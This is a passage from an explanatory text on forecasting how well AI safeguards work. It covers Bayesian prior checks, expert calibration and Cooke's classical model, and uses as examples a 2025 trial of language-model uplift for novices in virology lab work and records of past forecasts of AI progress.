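Two successes have a probability of 38%, and three have 25%. If the long-run share were certain to be exactly 60%, three failures would have a probability of only 6%. The panel's prior gives 9% because the panel could be wrong about the 60%.

The organiser can show these percentages to the experts before anyone adopts the safeguard. If an expert thinks three failures in a row are practically impossible, the prior they gave doesn't match their beliefs, and they can correct it before there are any results to defend it against.

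The check also catches priors with odd implications. Beta(0.6, 0.4) has the same mean of 60% but the weight of only one imagined case, so it looks cautious. Yet it gives a 64% chance that three adoptions will either all succeed or all fail, which an expert who asked for a cautious prior is unlikely to have intended. The chance is this high because the prior puts much of its probability on success rates near 0 and 1.

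### Conflict between the prior and the results

Once results arrive, the same calculation shows how surprising they are. If the prior made them very improbable, there is a prior-data conflict. A common convention is to declare a conflict if results at least as extreme as the observed ones had a probability below 5% under the prior.

With three cases, the panel's prior cannot fail this test. Even three failures have a probability of 9%. A fourth failure only just crosses the threshold:

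4/10 × 5/11 × 6/12 × 7/13 = 4.9%

A check on four cases will often miss a bad prior too. If the true long-run share were 20%, a third of what the panel expects, all four adoptions would fail only 41% of the time. Ten cases would be no better, because only zero or one success would count as a conflict on the low side, and a safeguard with a 20% share would produce that result 38% of the time. Passing a check on a few cases is therefore weak support for the prior.

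Vague priors also fail the check less easily. The optimist's Beta(8,2) prior conflicts with the results after three failures in a row, while a flat prior does so only after 20. Because the flat prior hardly rules anything out, passing the check is very weak evidence for it.

When the results conflict with the forecast, the forecaster still has to find the cause. The panel may have misjudged the safeguard, a new detector may have inflated the incident counts, or all four developers may have bought the same faulty filter. It may also be bad luck, since even with a sound prior, four straight failures would occur about one time in 20. A robust mixture prior automatically limits the effect of a mistaken panel, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

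### Checking the model after updating it

In a posterior predictive check, the forecaster uses the updated distribution to test whether the model could have produced data like those observed. The check can reveal faults in the model's structure that a better prior would not fix.

Suppose twelve developers adopt the safeguard and six succeed. That total fits the forecast, whose updated mean is 55%, but the six that succeeded all bought their filter from one supplier and the six that failed all bought theirs from another. The model treats the twelve adoptions as interchangeable, so all 924 ways of choosing which six succeed are equally likely under it. Only two of them match the suppliers exactly, a probability of 0.2%, which indicates that the forecaster has been treating two different safeguards as one.

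A posterior predictive check is a poor test of the prior, however, because it uses the same results both to update the forecast and to test it. After four failures, the updated distribution is Beta(6,8), which gives a 14% chance that another four adoptions would all fail. The prior gave four failures a 4.9% chance. The results no longer look surprising, but only because the update has moved the forecast towards them. A more flexible model could hide the problem completely. If the forecaster took the observed success rate of 0% as the long-run share, the model would predict four failures with certainty, but this perfect fit would be no reason to trust the next forecast.

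To avoid this problem, the forecaster can test the model on results that were not used to fit it. One way is to write down a prediction for the next case before seeing its result. With existing data, the forecaster can use cross-validation, which means leaving out each case in turn, fitting the model to the others, and predicting the omitted case. The prior predictive check also avoids the problem, because each fraction in the product above is the predicted probability of a case's result given only the prior and earlier cases.

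### A laboratory trial and its forecasts

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

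The participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

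Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had expected before the results were in. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
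| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had expected even higher rates than the median forecaster did. When planning the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science studies, as they did for the Colombian export programme.

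If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12%, about nine of the 76 would have succeeded, and the probability of five or fewer successes would have been 9%, so that forecast passes the check. If the true rate with language models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have succeeded, and the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

But a median doesn't show how unsure a forecaster was. Someone who expected a 27% success rate and gave that opinion the weight of ten imagined cases would have put the probability of four or fewer successes at about 4%, so the result still conflicts with the forecast, but only barely.

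Whether the trial contradicts the forecast also depends on whether the uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Taken at face value, the medians imply that language models would add 15 percentage points to the success rate, or multiply it by 2.25. A 95% interval for the difference between the two groups is about −10 to +7 points, which excludes 15. But Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. The trial therefore contradicts the forecast that more than a quarter of novices would succeed with language models, but not the forecast that the models would roughly double a low success rate.

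The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people succeeded. At the internet group's success rate, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The forecasters' median forecasts imply that the odds would rise by a factor of about 2.7.

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates and virologists were furthest away, but the groups were small. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with the specialists, on both forecasts, and none of the four differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.065 to 0.73). When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

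Which group was more accurate also depends on the quantity compared. The virologists' medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that they would double it. The virologists were closer to the observed ratio, although they overestimated both rates by more than the superforecasters did. All 77 people were predicting a single trial, and only scores over many questions would show which kind of forecaster is better.

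### Results for the individual tasks

The results for individual tasks were more favourable to language models. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that participants with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%). Their success rate for assembling DNA was slightly lower (16% against 18%).

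After the main result turned out to be uninformative, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical model, using cross-validation to choose between several versions. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Cross-validation guards against choosing a version just because it fits the data closely, but it doesn't correct for deciding to pool the tasks after seeing the results. The estimate would be more convincing if it predicted the result of a second trial.

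Forecasts are commonly built by multiplying average success rates, and the task results also allow a check on this method. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 18% produced the virus and 16% assembled the DNA, compared with 12% and 18% in the other group. Multiplying these rates, which assumes that success at one task is independent of success at the other, predicts that about four of the 153 participants would complete all three. Nine did, which would happen only about 2% of the time under independence. As with the careful and careless developers, the same people tended to succeed at both tasks.

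### Whether the forecasters revised as they had said

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. They had also forecast the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered this forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

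Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would believe if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of novices succeeded with language models, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.3%. It would be 0.7% if 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded.

Asking such questions in advance lets researchers check whether people later revise their forecasts as they said they would. The median forecast for a hypothetical success rate of 5% is close to the 0.2% that the group gave after learning that the real rate was 5.2%, so the group as a whole seems fairly consistent. But the hypothetical trial used newer models, and individuals can revise their forecasts in opposite directions without changing the median. A proper check would compare each person's answer to the hypothetical question with their later forecast,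 but Parry and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Some inconsistencies would show up even before the results. Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person would make after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For instance, someone might expect a risk of 0.7% after a trial with a large uplift and 0.2% after any other trial. If they think a large uplift has a probability of 20%, their forecast today should be

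0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%

If they say 0.6% instead, at least one of their answers must be wrong.

The small fall in the median could still be reasonable, even though the trial surprised most forecasters, because the outbreak question also counts laboratory accidents and attacks by experts. Suppose novices using language models account for a sixth of the 0.3%, and the risk from them is proportional to their success rate in the laboratory. Lowering that rate from 27% to 5% would reduce the total only to about 0.26%. The one-sixth share is invented, and a forecaster who attributed most of the risk to novices should have lowered their estimate much more.

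The forecasts in the second survey were also closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

### What the trial implies for safeguards

Developers had switched off the safety classifiers on the models used in the trial, so the trial measured the uplift that a safeguard would have to remove. As with the malware safeguard, withholding a model from novices can remove at most the uplift the model gives them.

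The forecasters' median estimates implied that a perfect safeguard would cut novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. Based on the trial's interval, the reduction would probably have been at most about 7 points, and possibly zero. A safeguard that novices could sometimes bypass would have had a smaller effect.

This limit applies to novices doing laboratory work with the models of mid-2025. Models may help more with other tasks or users, so a safeguard could have a larger effect there. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

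A safeguard may also be worth building before models give novices any uplift. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, argues that developers should not wait for a trial to reveal a danger, because good classifiers take months to develop. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that next year's models will raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, and that otherwise they won't raise it at all. A perfect safeguard would remove 5 points on average, even if it would have removed nothing in 2025.

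### Why the result does not settle the matter for later models

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR. Participants got access to GPT-5 only from 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 only from 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August. Many also made limited use of the models they had. For example, about 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

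A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks gives a more specific reason to expect different results from newer models. The original data suggested that language models had given participants enough help with the DNA task, and that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. Of the 60 participants with language models who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed.

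Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 participants ordered a mix of correct and incorrect pieces of DNA, then used the incorrect ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56. The models often gave bad advice on a step that needs no laboratory skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

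If a newer model had led all 60 participants to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This is a rough upper estimate. The true figure would probably be lower, because the 29 who got this step right may also have been better at the laboratory work. The estimate covers only one of the three core tasks, but it shows how fixing one kind of mistake could change the result.

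The forecasters expected slower change. After they learned the results, their median forecast for the success rate with language models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, but a trial's result could easily fall outside that range despite this close agreement. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would often put the result of a trial with 77 people below 5% or above 9%.

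No completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either a version of Beam or another developer's model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Such a small trial is weak evidence for that conclusion, and comparing two models does not show how much either adds to an internet search. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

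METR proposes repeating trials like the 2025 one about every six months. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Until someone repeats it, a forecaster has to treat the 2025 result as a case from an earlier group of models and give it less weight.

### Partial validation when the harm has not occurred

The trial tested one part of a larger forecast. The final outcome in that forecast, an AI-enabled epidemic, has never occurred. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without checking it against outcomes, yet the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. Their workshop did not resolve this dilemma, but it identified several partial checks.

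One check is to test parts of the model in randomised trials. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier biorisk study, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if AI had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But novices who had o3 in the laboratory completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. A modeller who had assumed that high test scores lead directly to laboratory success would have to weaken that link.

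The modeller should compare a trial's result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. If the model were updated first, any agreement between the two would be partly due to the update.

An accurate estimate of one component is not evidence that the others are accurate. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial could not test whether novices could obtain them. It also could not show how many people would try to make a dangerous virus, or what would happen if one of them released it. If a modeller multiplies five quantities to estimate the risk and a trial confirms one of them, an error in another could still make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

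Sensitivity analysis helps a modeller decide which component to test by varying one uncertain input at a time and measuring how much the forecast changes. The earlier estimate was that better chatbot replies reduce total harm by *s* × *r*, where *s* is the share of the harm that bad replies cause and *r* is the reduction in bad replies. Raising *s* from 2% to 10% increases the estimated benefit from 1.3% to 6.5% when *r* is 65%, whereas raising *r* from 39% to 65% increases it only from 3.9% to 6.5% when *s* is 10%. To improve the forecast, a developer should therefore study *s* before refining the measurement of *r*.

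Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. But a model can pass both tests and still be wrong, because sensitivity analysis covers only the inputs in the model and the ranges the modeller considers plausible. It cannot reveal a route to harm that the modeller left out.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Two models may give very different estimates of the annual damage from cyberattacks but both predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. That may be enough for a funder choosing between the safeguards, although the agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts. A regulator who wants to ban any system whose expected damage exceeds a fixed amount would need a reliable estimate of the damage itself.

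Where there are records of past harm, the modeller can also backtest the model by running it on earlier years and comparing its output with what happened. Cybersecurity has more of these records than most fields, but workshop participants warned that sources differ greatly in their estimates of damage. If one source estimates a year's losses at $100 million and another at $300 million, a prediction of $110 million will look accurate against the first and badly wrong against the second.

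Common databases of software vulnerabilities also typically don't record AI's role in an attack, even when another source has confirmed it. A backtest may therefore show that a model predicts the total number of attacks well without testing its estimate of uplift, the contribution from AI that a safeguard is supposed to remove.

Backtests can also end up checking a model against the data used to fit it. A modeller who already knows how many attacks took place in 2025 may adjust the assumptions, perhaps without noticing, until the model reproduces that number. A stronger test would be to freeze the model now, publish its forecast for next year's attacks, and choose in advance which source will supply the count.

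## Calibration: how far expert judgement can be trusted

With only three or four cases, a forecast depends mostly on the experts who supplied the prior, and the main evidence about their reliability is their record on other questions. Experts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events they consider 80% likely should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one event is not enough to judge it.

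An expert can be well calibrated but of little use. If half of all safeguards succeed, someone who gives every safeguard a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help a developer choose between them, because the forecasts contain no information about which ones will succeed. Accuracy, or how close the forecasts come to what happened, depends on both calibration and informativeness. Agreement between experts does not show that they are calibrated, because they may all share the same mistake.

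### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

The Brier score measures accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The scorer subtracts the stated probability from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the result, and averages the squares over all forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an expert forecasts 20 adoptions of various safeguards. She gives ten of them an 80% chance, and seven succeed. She gives the other ten a 20% chance, and three succeed. Fourteen of her forecasts were on the right side of 50% and six were on the wrong side, so her score is

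(14 × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8²) / 20 = 0.22

Statisticians split this score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

0.22 = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25

The calibration error is the average squared gap between her forecasts and how often the events happened. The gap is 10 percentage points in both groups, so the error is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution measures how well she separated the successes from the failures. The success rates in her two groups, 70% and 30%, are each 20 points from the overall rate of 50%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when half of them happen.

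Someone who had said 50% all 20 times would have had no calibration error and no resolution, and would have scored 0.25. The expert is worse calibrated but more accurate. Anyone who knows that she exaggerates can correct her forecasts to 70% and 30%, which would have scored 0.21. No such correction could improve the 50% forecasts, because they are the same for every case.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a person who always forecasts 5% scores 0.0475 without any skill.

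### How slowly a record builds up

If an expert gives each of ten events an 80% chance and only seven happen, that is little evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated expert would see seven or fewer happen 32% of the time. Intervals can be more informative. If an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities and only six contain the true value, the result is harder to attribute to chance, because a calibrated expert would get six or fewer right about 1% of the time.

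Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. Suppose an expert's "90%" intervals contain the truth 80% of the time, and the organiser objects only if a calibrated expert would do that badly less than 5% of the time. With ten questions, the organiser has a 12% chance of noticing the problem. With 50 questions, the chance is still only 56%. Few AI researchers have answered 50 questions with known outcomes, and related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

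A poor record should still change the prior. The Beta(6,4) prior in the running example came from a 90% interval of 35% to 83%. If the same experts' 90% intervals had contained the truth only 60% of the time, the forecaster could treat that range as a 60% interval. With the same mean, the prior would then be Beta(1.8, 1.2), which is equivalent to three imagined cases instead of ten, so early failures would lower the forecast much further. The correction is rough, because six hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

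Large forecasting platforms have much longer records. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, where events overall happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But good average calibration can hide opposite errors. Blizovsky's Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026) reports that, in the same analysis, the platforms overestimated probabilities in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which used data from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, found that prices for political events tended to be too close to 50%, and that calibration varied with the subject, the time left until the outcome and the size of the trades. A good record on elections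 is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on AI safeguards.

### Cooke's classical model

An organiser who has no track record for the experts can create a small one during the elicitation. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for doing this, which he called the classical model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis that data can contradict.

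The organiser adds seed questions to the questions of interest. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes these as closely related questions whose answers the researchers already know or will learn during the study. Experts don't have to know the answers, but they should be able to give suitable intervals that capture most of the true values, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which describes a study of foodborne disease. For an AI safeguard, a seed question could ask how many incidents a developer will report next quarter, or what a filter scored in a test whose results are not yet public.

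For each question, the expert typically gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organiser counts how often the truth fell into each range and calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the observed share in each range and *p* is the expected share. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large. It is a p-value, so a high score is good.

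The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is, compared with a flat distribution over a range that the organiser chooses. It is

Σ p ln(p / r)

where *r* is the share of the flat distribution in each of the expert's four ranges. Narrow intervals give a high score.

Here is how two invented experts would compare after ten seed questions, if each gave equally wide intervals every time on a scale from 0 to 100:

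| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer (5th percentile, median, 95th percentile) | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 3, 3, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.008 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product of the scores | 0.19 | 0.009 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |

Each expert's calibration score is multiplied by their information score, and their weight is their share of the total of these products. The bold expert's answers are five times as informative as her colleague's, but her calibration score is about a hundredth of his or hers, so she has little influence. All four of her misses were too low. If two had been too low and two too high, her calibration score would have been 0.10. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* explains that information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so an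 expert cannot make up for poor calibration with narrow intervals. The method also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a threshold, which the organiser sets by optimisation, so the bold expert might be left out altogether.

### The dispute over performance weights

Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate on seed questions. Their *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance gave better combined judgements than weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison favours performance weights, because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them.

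In 2008, Robert Clemen used cross-validation on 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time, and found that weighting experts by performance had no clear advantage over weighting them equally. Cooke objects that leaving out single questions is biased against performance weighting. If an expert was badly wrong about one question, removing it improves her score, so she gets more weight on the question she got wrong. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) discusses several such attempts at cross-validation.

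For 62 studies, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, written by researchers who had used Cooke's method to forecast sea-level rise, cites Eggstaff's results as strong support for performance weights. But many of those splits used very few questions to set the weights, so Colson and Cooke preferred to use 80% of the questions. Performance weights then beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good.

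Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. On questions not used to set the weights, their calibration score was about 75% of the score for equal weights, but they made up for this by being about twice as informative. Whether performance weights are better therefore depends partly on how much the user minds intervals that are too narrow. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of invasive carp in Lake Erie, also found that performance weights lost some of their advantage on new questions but remained better than equal weights.

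For the first few adoptions of a safeguard, a prior that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too wide, because it makes the forecaster slow to learn from failures. This favours weighting the experts equally unless the organiser has enough good seed questions. Seed questions are worth asking even if the experts are weighted equally, because they can show that every expert's intervals are too narrow, a problem that no set of weights can fully correct.

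### Forecasts of AI progress

Most of the available records on AI concern what models can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a second summary of the biorisk study, describes one large forecasting error. Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This is only one question, and a forecaster whose median date is 2032 may still see some chance of it happening within months. But the same people were also forecasting how much this ability would raise the risk of an epidemic, and they were treating the ability as a problem for the next decade.

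The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a longer record. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had known answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on their accuracy. On four of them, AI did much better than most people had expected. The figures are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

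| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts see the four missed AI forecasts as a single correlated failure, since all AI abilities tend to improve together, and expect forecasters to do better later. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance would equal the probability given to the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists. Correlation is therefore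 a better defence of the specialists than of the superforecasters.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did much better than members of the public. On climate technology, forecasters erred in the other direction and overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected facilities to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

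Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. An organiser forecasting a safeguard's effect should compare the panel with similar rules, such as "no effect" or "the same effect as last time". If the panel does no better than these rules over many safeguards, it isn't worth consulting.

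### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers new questions every month. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model in 2026 to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A comment below the post adds that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three between them.

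A later survey asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. By 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

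Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared several of its forecasts with events up to October 2026 and found that most had been too slow (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most panelists had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. However, they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

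Such interim tallies exaggerate the bias. Events can show by May that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. Someone who checked only the questions with early answers would therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the panel were well calibrated. The final results for 2026 will be better evidence if the panel's organisers score every question.

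Some published figures are reported as probabilities of an event but come from a different question. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a report presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress, although the survey had asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panelists to call it rapid, would answer 25% to the survey's question while putting the probability of rapid progress at 0%. Scoring the 25% as a probability would make this person look badly calibrated.

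LEAP still has one advantage over one-off surveys because it questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date at which AI researchers expected human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The change could reflect real progress or the old habit of predicting that such AI is 15 to 25 years away, and it is harder to tell which because the surveys sampled different researchers.

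### Forecasts of effects

Forecasting the effect of an intervention is a different task from forecasting a benchmark score, and experts' track records on the two differ. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and AI researchers predicted 38%. With AI allowed, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). Relative to working without AI, they took almost twice as long as the economists had predicted (1.19 / 0.61 ≈ 1.95).

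The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. This matters for any forecaster who uses participants' impressions instead of measurements.

METR has since become less sure how the result applies to later tools. In February 2026, it published data from a larger follow-up. Among programmers who had taken part before, AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It therefore changed the design of its experiments. The original forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025, but the new figures show that a forecast that is badly wrong about current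 tools can be roughly right about those released a year later.

Forecasters did better in a study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope. The economists paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and varied the incentive, using small payments, donations to charity and comparisons with other workers, among others. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), 208 academic experts forecast the results of 15 of these treatments. Their average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field of research did not predict who would be accurate.

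A sizeable minority of the experts in *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) wrongly expected very small payments to make people work less than no payment would. The experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts but were no better at ranking the treatments. A funder who only needs to know which of several safeguards works best may therefore gain less from experts than a developer who needs to know how well one of them works.

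In *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), DellaVigna and Pope repeated the experiment with changes to the participants, the task and other features. The results held up across demographic groups better than experts had expected, but changed more when the task changed. This is a reason to be careful when applying a safeguard's result to a different use of AI, though the experiment's task, pressing keys for ten minutes, is much simpler than running a safeguard for six months.

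### Whether skill carries over to interventions

Forecasters often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but they overestimated how much it would help people in METR's trial and in the laboratory trial with novices. This may be because they overestimated how closely test performance corresponds to success in practice. If so, experts who have learned to predict benchmark scores may still be too optimistic about a safeguard, particularly one that depends on people using it properly. Past underestimates of AI progress do not justify raising every AI forecast.

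DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy did carry over between treatments in the same experiment. They picked out the best non-expert forecasters by their accuracy on some of the treatments, and this group then did better than the academic experts on the rest. The best seed questions for a safeguard panel would therefore be about the measured effects of earlier safeguards. Medical researchers have come closer to this. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* applied Cooke's method to treatments for obstetric fistula, an injury caused by childbirth, and asked about quantities doctors could in principle observe, such as the rate of long-term disability in a given group of patients.

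There is also evidence that accuracy depends on the form of the question. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It also reports that the AI systems the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to observe its effect directly. Nobody can do this with a law, and skill at a game may not transfer to policy, but the experiment could show whether forecasters who predict outcomes well also predict the effects of decisions well.

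Forecasts about interventions can be hard to score even after a relevant event occurs. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count, because the models had already been released. A panelist who had correctly expected one of these governments to intervene that summer would get no credit for it yet.

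### Probabilities of an unprecedented catastrophe

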